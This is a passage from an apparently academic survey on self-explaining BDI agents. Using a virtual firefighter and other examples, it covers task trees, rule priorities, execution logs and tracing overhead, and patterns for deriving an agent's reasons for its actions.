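Hierarchical task analysis, an established technique for studying skilled work, was in use before anyone wanted agents to explain themselves. It breaks a main task into a tree of subtasks and connects a person's reasoning to visible actions. Harbers and colleagues chose it for characters in virtual training because such characters perform fairly well-defined tasks. To turn the tree into a BDI agent, they treated the tasks as goals and the conditions for adopting them as beliefs, a correspondence they credit to Sardina, de Silva and Padgham. A tree that starts as a description of how firefighters work will probably use terms that a trainee firefighter recognises.

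Hierarchical task network (HTN) planners build similar trees automatically. A planner starts with a high-level task and uses stored recipes to break it into smaller ones until only primitive actions remain. Lavindra de Silva describes both HTN planners and BDI agents as expanding subgoals based on hierarchy and context, and has formally worked out how to insert existing HTN hierarchies into a BDI agent's own tree.

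An HTN planner looks ahead through the tree to the consequences of each choice before it recommends an action, while a BDI agent usually chooses a branch, starts acting and deals with the next choice when it gets there. For example, an HTN planner might reject a hose because the tank would run dry halfway through the job, whereas a BDI agent would check only that there is water now. An explainer can therefore find the BDI agent's reasons for choosing the hose in the adoption conditions, but the tree alone does not contain the planner's reason for rejecting it, which is the prediction that the tank would run dry.

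### The firefighter as a tree, as rules and as facts

The virtual firefighter from 2010 has the main goal of handling an incident. It can do two things about one: save a victim, if there is one, and extinguish the fire, if there is one. To save a victim, it goes to the house and carries the person away. To extinguish a fire, it uses water if any is available and foam if not. Using water means going to the house and then putting water on the fire. With the relation types in brackets, the tree looks like this:

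```
handle_incident                        (if)
    save_victim        if victim       (seq)
        go_to_house
        carry_away
    extinguish_fire    if fire         (one)
        use_water      if water        (seq)
            go_to_house
            water_on_fire
        use_foam       if no water
```

Suppose the agent arrives, sees smoke and hears the sounds of a fire. It infers there is a fire and adopts the goal of extinguishing it. It believes water is available, so it goes to the house and starts hosing. Then it sees a victim. It believes that saving a person is more urgent than saving a building, so it interrupts the hosing and carries the victim away.

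The designers wrote the program in 2APL. In AgentSpeak notation, and without the lines that update the agent's beliefs, their rules come to this:

```
fire :- smoke & sounds.

+!handle_incident : victim            <- !save_victim.
+!handle_incident : fire              <- !extinguish_fire.
+!extinguish_fire : fire & water      <- !use_water.
+!extinguish_fire : fire & not water  <- use_foam.
+!use_water       : fire & water      <- go_to_house; water_on_fire.
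+!save_victim                         <- go_to_house; carry_away.
```

A person can recover the tree from these rules by matching each subgoal in a plan's body with the plan that it triggers. An agent that can search only its belief base can't do this, because its plans aren't in there. It needs the tree as facts. The facts below are an illustration in Prolog notation, not code from the original agent:

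```
goal(handle_incident).   goal(save_victim).
goal(extinguish_fire).   goal(use_water).

child(handle_incident, 1, save_victim).
child(handle_incident, 2, extinguish_fire).
child(save_victim,     1, go_to_house_for_victim).
child(save_victim,     2, carry_away).
child(extinguish_fire, 1, use_water).
child(extinguish_fire, 2, use_foam).
child(use_water,       1, go_to_house_for_fire).
child(use_water,       2, water_on_fire).

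relation(handle_incident, if).
relation(save_victim,     seq).
relation(extinguish_fire, one).
relation(use_water,       seq).

adopt_if(save_victim,     victim).
adopt_if(extinguish_fire, fire).
adopt_if(use_water,       water).
adopt_if(use_foam,        not(water)).
```

The number in a `child` fact is the child's position, which matters only when the relation has a fixed order. Anything that appears as a child but not as a goal is an action.

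The agent can now query its task structure like any other belief. Querying the parent of `carry_away` returns `save_victim`, and querying the adoption condition of `save_victim` returns `victim`. By querying for parents repeatedly, the agent can trace any action back to the main goal, which is the core of most methods for explaining an action. These beliefs also include branches the agent never took, and they remain after it has saved the victim and dropped the goal. Jason's queries about current goals miss both cases. However, the beliefs don't record which branch the agent took on a particular occasion.

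Going to the house appears in two places, so it has two names in the facts. With a single name, the agent would find two parents for it and could not tell whether it had gone there for the fire or for the victim. *AgentSpeaX* has a similar requirement. Winikoff and colleagues assume that each step appears in only one plan instance, so the programmer has to rename any step that appears in more than one.

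Renaming doesn't help when one trip serves two purposes. If the firefighter goes to the house to put out the fire and sees the victim on arrival, it doesn't have to go there again. A tree can't show that a trip made for the fire also helped with the rescue, because each action has only one parent. The firefighter's designers took inspiration from GPGP, a framework for coordinating small teams of agents. Its task structures allow links between branches, for example when achieving one goal makes another easier. In the belief base, such a link would be one more fact, such as `helps(go_to_house_for_fire, save_victim)`.

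### Trees that contain themselves

Goals that appear underneath themselves are common in BDI programs, though the firefighter's tree has none. Winikoff and colleagues use a cleaning robot that checks a series of locations for garbage. While it finds none, its plan for the goal `check(slots)` is to move to the next location and then pursue `check(slots)` again. A tree of this plan would be infinitely deep, and a fact recording it would make `check(slots)` a child of itself. An agent that searched for the main goal by looking up one parent after another would keep returning to `check(slots)`.

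Their solution is to store a fact for each occasion on which the agent used a plan, instead of one fact for the plan in general. The fact contains the time at which the agent selected the plan, the plan's label, its trigger, its context condition and its body, and each step in the body has a time too. With the times filled in, the robot's first round looks like this:

```
p(1, checkslot_rec, goal(check(slots)), not(garbage(r1)),
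     [(1, act(next(slot))), (2, goal(check(slots)))]).
```

At time 1 the robot was pursuing `check(slots)` and believed that there was no garbage at its location, so it moved on. The same goal came up again at time 2. Because the two occurrences have different times, the robot can trace a later action back through the rounds without looping. However, the number of facts grows for as long as the robot runs, whereas the firefighter's tree stays the same size no matter how many fires the agent fights. A fixed tree and a separate record of what the agent did are therefore enough for a small, non-recursive task.

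### What the program text leaves out

The firefighter has two rules for `handle_incident` and two for `extinguish_fire`, and the rules in each pair have the same trigger but different conditions. Water and foam are alternative ways to extinguish a fire, but a victim and a fire are separate jobs, and the agent must do both if it finds both. The program text does not mark this difference. In 2APL, the agent gets to the second job because the interpreter keeps trying a goal until the agent has achieved it, so `handle_incident` remains a goal once the victim is safe. In AgentSpeak, a programmer would have to post the goal again. The facts `relation(handle_incident, if)` and `relation(extinguish_fire, one)` make the difference between separate jobs and alternatives explicit.

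The programmer must also decide which parts of the tree should be goals in the 2APL sense and which should be plans. A goal stays in the goal base under its own name, so the agent can easily cite it in an explanation. But the interpreter tries every goal in every cycle. If extinguishing the fire is a goal, the agent has to drop it explicitly before turning to the victim, because it can't pursue both at once. As a plan, its remaining steps could wait in the plan base. However, the designers warn that an agent built mostly from plans can easily lose track of which plan an action belongs to, especially after an interruption.

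Priorities are harder to recover than relation types. The firefighter that allows for explosions has one rule each for danger, victim and fire, and the interpreter uses the first whose condition holds. Doan (2013) observes that BDI languages typically limit programs to a single, hard-coded deliberation strategy like this one, which leaves the order of the rules as the programmer's means of setting priorities. For a burning house with a victim inside, the possible orders have these results:

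| Order of the rules | No danger of explosion | Danger of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, victim, fire | Saves the victim | Fights the fire |
| Danger, fire, victim | Fights the fire | Fights the fire |
| Victim first | Saves the victim | Saves the victim |
| Fire first | Fights the fire | Fights the fire |

Only the top row is what the designers wanted. The bottom row shows how hard the fault can be to notice. When there is a danger of explosion, the agent whose fire rule comes first does the right thing, but it does so because it believes there is a fire. If asked why it left the victim waiting, it would mention the fire but not the danger of explosion. A trainee who had seen only this incident could not know that the agent makes victims wait at every fire.

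Storing the order of the rules as facts helps to some extent. In *AgentSpeaX*, each plan has a number, as in `plan_num(checkslot_rec, 1)`, so the explainer can work out which plans the interpreter considered earlier and why it couldn't use them. But Winikoff and colleagues don't treat a plan's position as a preference. Their explainer reports a preference only if the programmer has supplied further information about preferences.

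A programmer can also write the firefighter's choice with explicit tests, as people tend to do on Jade, a platform for agents written in Java:

```
if not explosion_danger:
    if victim: save_victim
    if fire:   extinguish_fire
else:
    extinguish_fire
    if victim: save_victim
```

The condition that reverses the priorities is now in the code, and the agent could log which branch it took, but within each branch the order of the lines still determines which job comes first. `victim` is just a test and `save_victim` just a procedure, and nothing connects either of them to the purpose of handling the incident. *A Methodology for Developing Self-explaining Agents for Virtual Training* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010) therefore uses a language that represents an agent's beliefs and goals explicitly, so that the agent can explain its actions by them. Something other than the order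 of the lines then has to set the priorities.

One option is to add them to the belief base:

```
before(save_victim, extinguish_fire) :- not(explosion_danger).
before(extinguish_fire, save_victim) :- explosion_danger.
```

This is close to the original model, in which the agent believes that saving a victim is more urgent. But if the interpreter still chooses by the order of the rules, these lines have no effect on what the agent does, and they become false as soon as somebody reorders the rules. It is safer to put the priorities where the interpreter will use them, in the context conditions:

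```
+!handle_incident : explosion_danger
    <- !extinguish_fire.
+!handle_incident : victim & not explosion_danger
    <- !save_victim.
+!handle_incident : fire & not victim & not explosion_danger
    <- !extinguish_fire.
```

These rules give the same result in any order because no two of the conditions can hold at once. In Winikoff's terms, the choice has become an `xone`. The agent can now cite the absence of an explosion danger as a condition for going to the victim. But each new priority makes the conditions longer, and the agent can no longer report a preference because it never has two options to compare.

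Neither version contains the reason for the priority, which is that an explosion could create many more victims. The firefighter's designers would call this a general belief because its truth does not depend on the situation, like the belief that combustion requires oxygen. Their other category is observation beliefs, such as the belief that somebody is in the house. The interpreter requires observation beliefs to choose a branch, but it can usually work without general beliefs, as with the coffee rule.

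### Choosing between trees that produce the same behaviour

Even when every relation and priority is explicit, the goals themselves may be the wrong ones to mention, as they were in the first version of the negotiation agent. Two of its actions show how the goals changed:

| Action | Goals in the first version | Goals in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Propose 40 hours a week | Explore each other's wishes on working hours, in order to explore all wishes | Work at most 40 hours, in order to have time to prepare a trip |
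| Accept a good bid | Go through the bidding phase | Make a world trip in a year |

The weakness of the first version matters especially because the training is meant to teach people to ask about interests when they negotiate. People often ask what the other side wants on each issue, such as the salary, but forget to ask about the interests behind it, such as paying a mortgage. An employer who knows the interests may find a better deal, for instance a lower monthly salary with a yearly bonus. The first agent has no interests to reveal because its tree contains only phases of a negotiation. The second agent can tell the trainee about the trip.

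Harbers and colleagues attribute the problem to the context of the explanation. They had described the task in procedural terms but wanted psychological explanations. An explanation can also be physical, social or organisational. Someone may leave a note on a colleague's desk so that she will find it, which is a physical explanation, or to remind her of something, which is a social one. Both are true, and a tree could contain either or both. Harbers and colleagues advise developers to decide which questions an agent should answer, and in which contexts, before choosing a model for it. They expect this to take some back-and-forth between subject experts, who know what kinds of explanation people need, and programmers, who know what the available platforms can represent.

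Smaller changes to a tree can also affect an agent's explanations. Suppose the coffee agent's shop plan has a subgoal `buy_coffee`, which consists of paying and collecting the cup. A programmer could move collecting the cup out of `buy_coffee` and put it directly under `get_shop_coffee`, alongside `buy_coffee`. If both goals are sequences, the agent still pays and then collects the cup. But if it explains an action by the goal immediately above, it will now give a different reason for collecting the cup. Harbers and colleagues make this point with an abstract tree and conclude that builders should pay careful attention to the internal structure, even where it doesn't affect behaviour.

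They give a more realistic case from firefighting. An officer has to report to the head officer, which involves going to him and telling him the new information. A builder can make going and telling neighbouring steps under the goal of reporting, or put going underneath telling, as the means to it. The first tree explains the officer's going by the goal of reporting, while the second explains it by the more specific goal of passing on new information. An agent that explains an action by citing the next goal in the sequence could give the same specific explanation from the first tree, so the best structure depends partly on how the agent will use it.

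Another guideline is that each goal should have only one kind of relation to its children. For example, someone who needs ingredients takes money and then either cycles or drives to the shop. Putting all three actions directly under `buy_ingredients` would make that goal part sequence and part choice, so the builder should insert a new subgoal, `go_to_shop`, with cycling and driving as its two options. The firefighter's facts follow this guideline, with a single `relation` fact for each goal.

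The guideline also creates a problem, because an agent asked why it is cycling to the shop can now answer that it wants to go to the shop. Harbers and colleagues accept some redundant goals because they make the tree easier to interpret. In such cases, they recommend that the agent skip a level and cite the goal of buying ingredients. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues address the problem in the design of the tree. They had people rate explanations and concluded that the goal directly above an action is the most important thing to mention by default, so it should be meaningful. For choices, they advise using a meaningful subgoal instead of an abstract act of choosing, or else including more elements in the explanation. In the firefighter's tree, the goal above `use_foam` is `extinguish_fire`, which is a sensible reason for using foam. If the designers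 had inserted a step called `choose_extinguisher` between them, the agent would have explained that it used foam because it wanted to choose an extinguisher.

Builders can apply the same care to the adoption conditions. When a step simply follows another, its condition may contain only internal bookkeeping, such as whether the agent has finished the previous step. Harbers and colleagues suggest adding a background belief that the agent always holds. For example, the condition for a firefighter agent to fetch a meter from the truck could include the belief that explosion meters measure explosion danger. A trainee learns something useful from this belief, but it never changes what the agent does, so it is doubtful whether it is one of the agent's reasons.

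## The execution log: what is recorded, when and by whom

The firefighter's tree shows what could lead to an action, but finding out what led to it on a particular occasion requires the execution log, which is recorded at the time of the action.

Sometimes the tree is enough to work out what happened. The firefighter uses foam only when it believes there is no water, so if it used foam, it must have believed that. This inference fails when an action can have more than one reason. The firefighter's designers give the example of a firefighter who searches a basement for a victim, either because he thought of it himself or because his commander told him to. An observer can't tell which. The difference matters because a commander who doesn't know he is in the basement may give an order that puts him in danger. A tree that covers both cases contains both reasons, so only a log can show which one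 applied, unless someone replays the situation with changes to see what alters the decision.

### What an entry has to contain

A detailed log can still be useless for explaining reasons. XAI, a 2004 explanation system, was part of a simulation for training light infantry company commanders. After an exercise, a trainee could ask about any soldier's state at a chosen moment. The system could report the soldier's location and health, but not why he had gone there, because it covered only his physical state. Its developers designed a second version to explain motives too, using data from whatever simulation it ran with. But they found that most simulations did not represent the characters' goals or the preconditions and effects of actions, so the second version couldn't give reasons either.

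For each action, an explainer needs a record of what the agent did, when it did it, the plan instance the action belonged to, the goal of that plan and the agent's beliefs when it selected the plan. Each use of a plan is a separate plan instance.

In the illustrative log below, the firefighter agent notices the victim when it reaches the house, before it has turned on the water. For simplicity, the agent stores `fire` as a belief instead of inferring it from smoke and sounds.

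| Time | Event | Plan instance | Goal | Beliefs at selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects a plan | p1 | `handle_incident` | `fire`, `water`, no `victim` |
| 2 | Selects a plan | p2, part of p1 | `extinguish_fire` | `fire`, `water`, no `victim` |
| 3 | Selects a plan | p3, part of p2 | `use_water` | `fire`, `water`, no `victim` |
| 4 | Does `go_to_house` | p3 | | |
| 5 | Starts to believe `victim` | | | |
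| 6 | Selects a plan and interrupts p3 | p4 | `save_victim` | `fire`, `water`, `victim` |
| 7 | Does `go_to_house` | p4 | | |
| 8 | Does `carry_away` | p4 | | |
| 9 | Stops believing `victim` | | | |
| 10 | Does `water_on_fire` | p3 | | |
| 11 | Stops believing `fire` | | | |

The rescue plan begins with going to the house, so the agent performs that step at time 7 although it is already there. The rows for actions don't repeat the goal and beliefs, because these can be looked up through the plan instance. For example, `carry_away` belongs to p4, which the agent selected at time 6 to save the victim.

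Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, defines entries like these formally for a version of AgentSpeak. In simplified notation, the main ones are:

```
succeeded(N, A, B, B')      the agent did action A
failed(N, A, B)             the agent tried action A and failed
called(N, D, B, B', Tr)     the agent pursued a subgoal
```

N is a step number that increases over time, B is the set of beliefs before the step, and B' is the set of beliefs after it. For a subgoal, D is the set of plans the agent could have used, and Tr is the trace of everything it did to pursue the subgoal.

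The firefighter's log contains no failures or unused plans, but an explanation may depend on either. Suppose the coffee agent goes to the shop, fails to pay and uses the kitchen plan instead. It does so partly because the shop plan failed, which a log of successful actions would not show. The set D shows that the kitchen plan was usable from the start. Without D, an explainer could not tell whether the agent had a choice when it set off for the shop.

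How much to record depends on the log's purpose. In *The Secret Life of Traces*, Ancona, Daoui and colleagues (2026) describe a trace as a sequence of pairs, each with a state and a "changer", which is anything that alters the state, such as an action, a belief update or a new goal. A monitor that checks whether an agent keeps to its specification needs only the changers, but an explainer also needs the states. For example, if an agent goes to a restaurant, the trip is the changer, but the reason for it is in the state, where the agent was hungry or the fridge was empty. The log can leave out the text of the plans because the explainer can look it up in the agent's plan library.

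### Logs in the agent's own belief base

A programmer can have the agent write its own log, by adding steps to its plans that store what it has just done. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, show how this looks in 2APL, the firefighter's language:

```
Monitor <- true | [ adopt(Check(X)); UpdateLog(Check(X),t) ]
```

The agent adopts the goal of checking X and then records that it adopted this goal at time t. If the record goes into the belief base, the agent can query it as it would any other belief. But the programmer has to add a line for every step that somebody might ask about, and the agent has to execute these lines in turn with its other steps.

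An interruption can therefore separate an action from its record. In AgentSpeak notation, with an update after each action, the firefighter's plan for using water looks like this:

```
+!use_water : fire & water
    <- go_to_house;    +at_house;
       water_on_fire;  -fire.
```

Suppose the agent puts out the fire but sees a victim before it reaches `-fire`, so it interrupts the plan to carry the victim away. If it then resumes the plan where it stopped, the update is late, and only questions asked in the meantime get wrong answers. If it instead restarts from the goal of handling the incident, it still has `fire` in its belief base and sets off to extinguish a fire that is already out. The firefighter's designers warn that later actions, such as informing headquarters, may then fail too.

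Putting each update before its action causes a different fault. The agent adds `at_house`, sees a victim in the street before it has moved, and interrupts the plan. When it resumes the plan, it believes it is already at the house. It may try to hose the fire from wherever it is standing, and its log contains a trip it never made.

In both cases the bookkeeping harms the agent's behaviour as well as its explanations, because the agent also uses the beliefs `fire` and `at_house` to decide what to do. A record that no plan uses, such as `did(water_on_fire)`, would be safer. It could still be missing or false when somebody asked about it, but it would not make the agent return to the fire.

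The designers' repair is to make each action and its update atomic, which means that the interpreter runs them as a unit and doesn't let the agent's other plans in between. 2APL has a notation for this:

```
use_water <- water and fire |
    <go_to_house; UpdateBelief(at_house)>;
    <water_on_fire; UpdateBelief(not fire)>
```

An interruption can now come before or after a bracketed pair, but not in the middle of it. The designers use the same device in the rule that makes the firefighter turn to a victim:

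```
OriginalPlan <- victim |
    <saveVictim; UpdateBelief(not victim)>;
    OriginalPlan
```

If the agent believes there is a victim, it first saves the victim and then continues with whatever plan it was executing. The update is essential because the rule keeps applying as long as the agent believes `victim`.

Atomic steps make an agent slower to react. The brackets in the last rule enclose an entire rescue, so if a danger of explosion arises halfway through, the agent can't turn to the fire until the rescue is finished. Brackets around single actions cause shorter delays. Brackets also don't check whether an action worked. `UpdateBelief(not fire)` records the fire as out because the programmer expected the water to extinguish it.

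### A module beside the program

A separate module can keep the log without adding steps to the agent's plans, so it can't interfere with them in this way. But its records can become false when the program changes. Suppose the module records "no water" as the reason whenever the agent uses foam, which is correct under the current rules. If a programmer later adds a rule for using foam on burning oil even when there is water, the module will record a false reason for each oil fire. Tests of the agent's behaviour won't reveal the fault, because the agent still handles these fires correctly.

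This module fails because it contains its own account of how the agent decides, not because it is separate. The explainer in *AgentSpeaX*, designed by Winikoff and colleagues, is also a separate program, but the agent first sends it the plans and then reports to it while running. The agent reports each action with the time and its current beliefs. It also reports each goal with its beliefs, and the explainer stores the matching plan instance with the details filled in. If the programmer adds the oil rule to an agent like this, the explainer can find the correct condition in the new plan, as long as the agent has sent the current version. The quality of the log then depends on where the reports come from.

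### Recording in the interpreter

Every plan selection passes through the interpreter, so a logger there can record all of them without relying on the programmer to add logging instructions. It can also record changes that no line of the program makes. In GOAL, for example, the interpreter automatically removes achieved goals. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, conclude from such cases that logging instructions in the program are not enough and that tracing has to be part of the interpreter.

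Omniscient debugging means recording a whole run so that a programmer can move backwards through it. Koeman and colleagues list earlier tools for ordinary programming languages, Java and Smalltalk, that made programs 2 to 300 times slower. They expected tracing to slow agent programs less, because an agent program makes far fewer high-level decisions than a Java program makes low-level changes to variables.

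To measure the cost, they ran a GOAL program in which four agents control characters in the shooting game Unreal Tournament. The figures are averages over ten one-minute runs for each type of trace:

| What the tracer stores | Reasoning cycles per minute, all agents | Storage per minute, all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Incoming percepts and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| The same, plus changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
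| The same, plus positions in the source code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The complete state every time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

The trace with source positions reduced the number of cycles by about 10 per cent. Storing complete states reduced it by about 90 per cent and took over 70 times as much space. Recording only external input added almost no overhead, but this trace contains no beliefs or goals. Recovering them requires running the agent again on the recorded input, which took about 2.5 seconds for a one-minute run and may give a different result if the agent makes random choices. When the trace included changes to beliefs and goals, moving from one end of the run to the other took about half a second.

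The trace with source positions grew steadily, reaching roughly 50 MB per agent after ten minutes. At that rate, an agent running continuously would produce about 7 GB a day. A household robot would probably produce less, since fewer events occur in a kitchen than in a shooting game, but someone would still have to decide how long to keep the log.

A slower agent might also behave differently, and the log would then accurately record a run that the logging had altered. Koeman and colleagues tested for this with student programs that control robots collecting coloured blocks, 84 with a single agent and 42 with three agents. They first ran the programs many times to find out which tests failed, then counted how many runs it took to reproduce all the failures with and without tracing. In nearly 23,000 runs, tracing hid no failures and introduced no new ones. The multi-agent programs needed 11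 runs on average to reproduce all their failures, and a few needed as many as 300. Tracing did not significantly change the number of runs needed (p = 0.43). This doesn't rule out small effects, and the researchers excluded a few extreme cases that took more than 500 runs, but it is good evidence that a log of this kind leaves an agent's behaviour largely unchanged. Because reproducing failures can take so many runs, it is also better to record what an agent did than to run it again and hope for the same behaviour.

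Jason has a logger that works on the same principle. In *An algorithmic debugging approach for BDI agents*, Ahlbrecht describes how a developer can add it with one Java file and one line of configuration. The logger stores only changes, so his debugger has to work through the log from the beginning to rebuild the agent's state at a given moment. For very long runs, he suggests saving a complete state from time to time and starting from the nearest one.

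#### From changes to decisions

A trace of beliefs and goals can show that the firefighter believed `victim` when it turned to the rescue, but not which plans it considered. In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) also recorded the plans an agent considers when they adapted the GOAL tracer to answer why-questions. They moved the tracer to the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a toolkit for building BDI languages, and used the language Gwendolen. Besides changes to beliefs, their log shows when the agent creates an intention, which intention it works on, which plans it finds usable, which conditions hold and which plan it selects.

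A Gwendolen agent normally works on one intention for a cycle and then moves it to the back of a queue, so the log mixes steps from several plans. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues therefore gave every intention an identification number. To explain an action, the program looks for the most recent plan selection with the same number.

The log is wordy. In one example, it uses half a dozen entries to record a robot adopting the goal of holding a piece of rubble and returning to the same intention. They also traced a small robot program in a second language without adapting the logger to it. That log was complete enough to follow but harder to read, because nobody had written a readable format for the language's plans. They describe the system as a prototype and don't report how much logging slows an agent down.

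Rodriguez and colleagues also record the criterion behind each decision. They use SARL, an agent language in which components communicate by sending events, and store the events in a database called EventStoreDB. Each decision produces an event that contains what triggered the decision, what information the agent looked up, which criterion it applied and what it did as a result. When the agent selects a plan, for example, the event contains the goal, the usable plans, the criterion "highest applicability" and the plan it chose.

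They tried this on a version of the coffee scenario. The agent rates each plan by multiplying scores for the quality of the coffee, its cost and whether the plan is currently possible. Kitchen coffee is bad but free, and a staff card is available, so the kitchen plan scores 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3. Office coffee is better and also free, but Ann is out, so that plan scores 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0. The event contains the ratings and the formulas used to calculate them. If the agent had chosen by plan order, as in Jason, there would have been no criterion to store.

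Belief updates in SARL also carry a list of the goals and plans that led to them. If a user asks why the agent has bad coffee, the system can therefore report that the agent selected the kitchen plan to get coffee. Because the database holds the whole history, a user can also ask about patterns over time, such as which places the agent visited or whether it ever gets coffee after three o'clock. A query can keep running while the agent works. With such a query, a user of the search-and-rescue drone would see it head for the closest object and then turn back to base when the battery runs low.

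Rodriguez and colleagues say that developers get this with little or no extra effort, but they don't report running times or the size of the database. The claim also applies only to decisions by the built-in goal engine. For the drone's battery rule, a programmer writes the log entry by hand, including the text "Recharge on LOW Battery", next to the line that changes the drone's destination. Someone could later change the rule without updating the text, so the explanation can stop matching the code, as it can with a separate module. In the goal engine, "highest applicability" is also text written next to the code that finds the highest rating, but only the engine's developers have to keep the two consistent.

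#### Jason's log and who can read it

A Jason programmer can turn on Ancona and colleagues' logging by choosing their extended versions of two standard Java classes, without changing the agent's plans. The new classes record what the agent perceives, its pending events, its options, its intentions and every selection it makes. Ancona and colleagues show part of the log of a cleaning robot called `r1`. The log of its third reasoning cycle begins with a list of its beliefs and plans. The robot then perceives its new position and some garbage, which produces two events, and it selects one after the other. All these lines have the same clock time, to the second, so an explainer has to rely on their order or on the cycle number.

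An entry that lists all the beliefs is easy to use because nobody has to reconstruct them. But writing such a list in every cycle resembles the option with the highest overhead in the GOAL experiment. Ancona and colleagues suggest filtering out whatever a particular task doesn't need, but give no figures for size or speed. They haven't yet automated the step from this log to the *AgentSpeaX* explainer. They translated the cleaning robot's log into Prolog by hand, though they expect a program could do this.

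An agent can't automatically access a log kept in the interpreter. The GOAL trace is for programmers, who open it in a debugger. In SARL, a human operator queries the database, although other agents can observe the same events. Rodriguez and colleagues leave an agent's reasoning about its own events to future work. In *AgentSpeaX*, an agent can answer a question itself by passing it to the explainer and sending back the result. This avoids the interrupted updates but gives up the main advantage of keeping the log in the belief base, which is that the agent can consult it directly.

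### Interruptions, repetition and changed beliefs

With the firefighter's log, an explainer can answer questions that it couldn't answer from the tree alone. If someone asks why the agent went to the house at time 4, the log entry leads to p3 and the goal of using water on the fire. An explainer that had only the tree and knew there was a victim might answer that the agent went to save the victim, because saving people has priority. The log rules this out, since the agent didn't believe `victim` until time 5.

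The designers point out that the correct answer can mislead too. "I went to the house to put out the fire" may suggest that the agent still hadn't seen the victim. A better answer would add that the agent switched goals on arrival and that the trip also helped the rescue. The log records the switch, but not that one trip served two purposes, which would have to come from a link between the branches of the tree.

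The interruption also affects the explanation of `water_on_fire` at time 10. The agent's most recently selected plan is p4, the rescue plan, so an explainer that used the last selection would wrongly link the hosing to saving the victim. The plan instance recorded in the entry correctly links it to p3. Winikoff's nested trace doesn't handle this case, because it records everything the agent does for a subgoal in one entry once the subgoal has succeeded or failed. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues note that his model assumes an agent finishes one plan before doing anything else.

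`go_to_house` appears twice in the log, at time 4 for the fire and at time 7 for the victim, so "Why did you go to the house?" is ambiguous unless the questioner says which occasion they mean. In *AgentSpeaX*, the question includes a time, and the explainer returns an empty set if the agent didn't do the action then. Winikoff imagines a programmer clicking on a step in the trace. Someone talking to a robot in a kitchen can't do that and probably wouldn't know the step number, so the robot would have to assume the latest occasion or ask which one they meant.

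Recursion, as in the cleaning robot's `check(slots)`, repeats goals as well as actions. Winikoff and colleagues asked their explainer why the robot picked up garbage at time 2. Two of the answer's eight parts were that there was no garbage at time 1 and that there was garbage at time 2. These would contradict each other without the times, which make clear that the first explains why the robot kept looking and the second why it stopped.

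The same rules can produce very long accounts. A robot that had checked a hundred empty locations would report finding nothing a hundred times before it mentioned the garbage. Ahlbrecht encountered a similar problem in debugging. When a goal keeps adding itself until the agent achieves it, the tree of what happened can turn into one long chain, and searching it is hardly better than going through the run step by step.

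Finally, the agent's beliefs may have changed by the time someone asks. After time 11, the firefighter believes neither `fire` nor `victim`, so its current beliefs do not explain why it went near the house. The table lists the beliefs at each selection, but one can also reconstruct them from a log that stores only changes. To find what the agent believed at time 6, one starts from its final beliefs, which contain `water`, and undoes the later changes. Undoing the change at time 11 restores `fire`, and undoing the one at time 9 restores `victim`, which gives the three beliefs in the table.

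Undoing logged changes recovers the agent's earlier states only if the log contains the changes that really happened. Suppose the agent carries out `-fire` when it no longer believes `fire`. The instruction changes nothing, but if the log recorded it as a deletion, undoing it would add a belief that the agent didn't have at that moment. Koeman and colleagues' tracer therefore compares each instruction with the agent's current state and stores only the difference.

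Inferred beliefs are harder to recover. If the firefighter infers `fire` instead of storing it, a log of changes to its stored beliefs contains only the smoke and the sounds. An explainer can recover the belief by applying the agent's inference rule to those entries, as long as it has the version of the rule that the agent used at the time. *AgentSpeaX* does this for simple rules, such as the rule that a room with debris in it is dirty. It doesn't yet trace rules that refer to themselves, rules that depend on something being absent, or conclusions that the agent could have reached in several ways.

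## Deriving the reasons for an action

Once an agent can query its task structure and has a log of what it did, it can work out its reasons. The simplest way is to start at the action and walk up the tree, collecting the goal and the adoption condition at each level. The firefighter's designers proposed this method for their agent. As an illustration, three lines of Prolog are enough to run it on the facts that describe the firefighter's tree:

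```
reason(X, goal(G))   :- child(G, _, X).
reason(X, belief(C)) :- adopt_if(X, C).
reason(X, R)         :- child(G, _, X), reason(G, R).
```

The first line finds the goal directly above X, and the second finds what the agent had to believe before it took X. The third repeats the search from that goal. For `use_foam`, the program returns the goal `extinguish_fire`, the belief that there was no water, the goal `handle_incident` and the belief that there was a fire. The agent wanted to handle the incident and believed there was a fire, so it wanted to extinguish the fire. It used foam because it believed there was no water.

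The designers would shorten this explanation to "I used foam because there was no water," since everyone at the scene knows that a firefighter wants to handle the incident, and most of them can see the fire.

Going to the house is harder to explain because it is part of two plans, one for using water and one for saving a victim. The agent's log may show which plan the trip belonged to, but an onlooker only sees a firefighter walking towards a house. The designers' rule is to follow both plans up the tree until they meet and report the beliefs that led the agent to choose between them. They meet at `handle_incident`, where the agent had to put either the victim or the fire first. If it chose the victim, it answers that it went to the house because there was a victim and saving a victim has priority over extinguishing a fire. The agent can mention this priority only if it stores it as a belief.

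### Fixed patterns

Walking to the top of a large tree collects too many reasons, so Harbers and colleagues defined five patterns that each select items at a fixed position relative to the action. The table applies these patterns to two of the firefighter's actions.

| Pattern | What it selects | Using foam | Going to the house for the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| G+1 | The goal directly above the action | Extinguish the fire | Use water |
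| G+2 | The goal two levels above | Handle the incident | Extinguish the fire |
| B+1 | The belief needed to adopt the action | There is no water | None |
| B+2 | The belief needed to adopt the goal above | There is a fire | There is water |
| Gnext | The goal or action that has to follow | None | Put water on the fire |

By default, they combine B+1 with G+1. If the action is one of several options, they replace G+1 with G+2, as in the earlier example of cycling to the shop. They add Gnext when the action is one of several actions that can come in any order and the goal above it is a step in a sequence. For example, a cook who takes flour from the cupboard is collecting ingredients so that she can mix them next.

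The rule for options doesn't suit every tree. Foam is one of two ways to extinguish a fire, so the firefighter would explain that it used foam because there was no water and it wanted to handle the incident. This explanation is true but leaves out the goal of extinguishing the fire.

The patterns also leave out the options the agent didn't take. Suppose the coffee agent would have gone to Ann's office if she had been in, and went to the shop because she was out. The patterns can return the fact that the agent had money and its goal of getting coffee from the shop, but not Ann's absence, because that condition belongs to a different branch. Winikoff objects that Harbers and colleagues defined particular patterns instead of a general algorithm.

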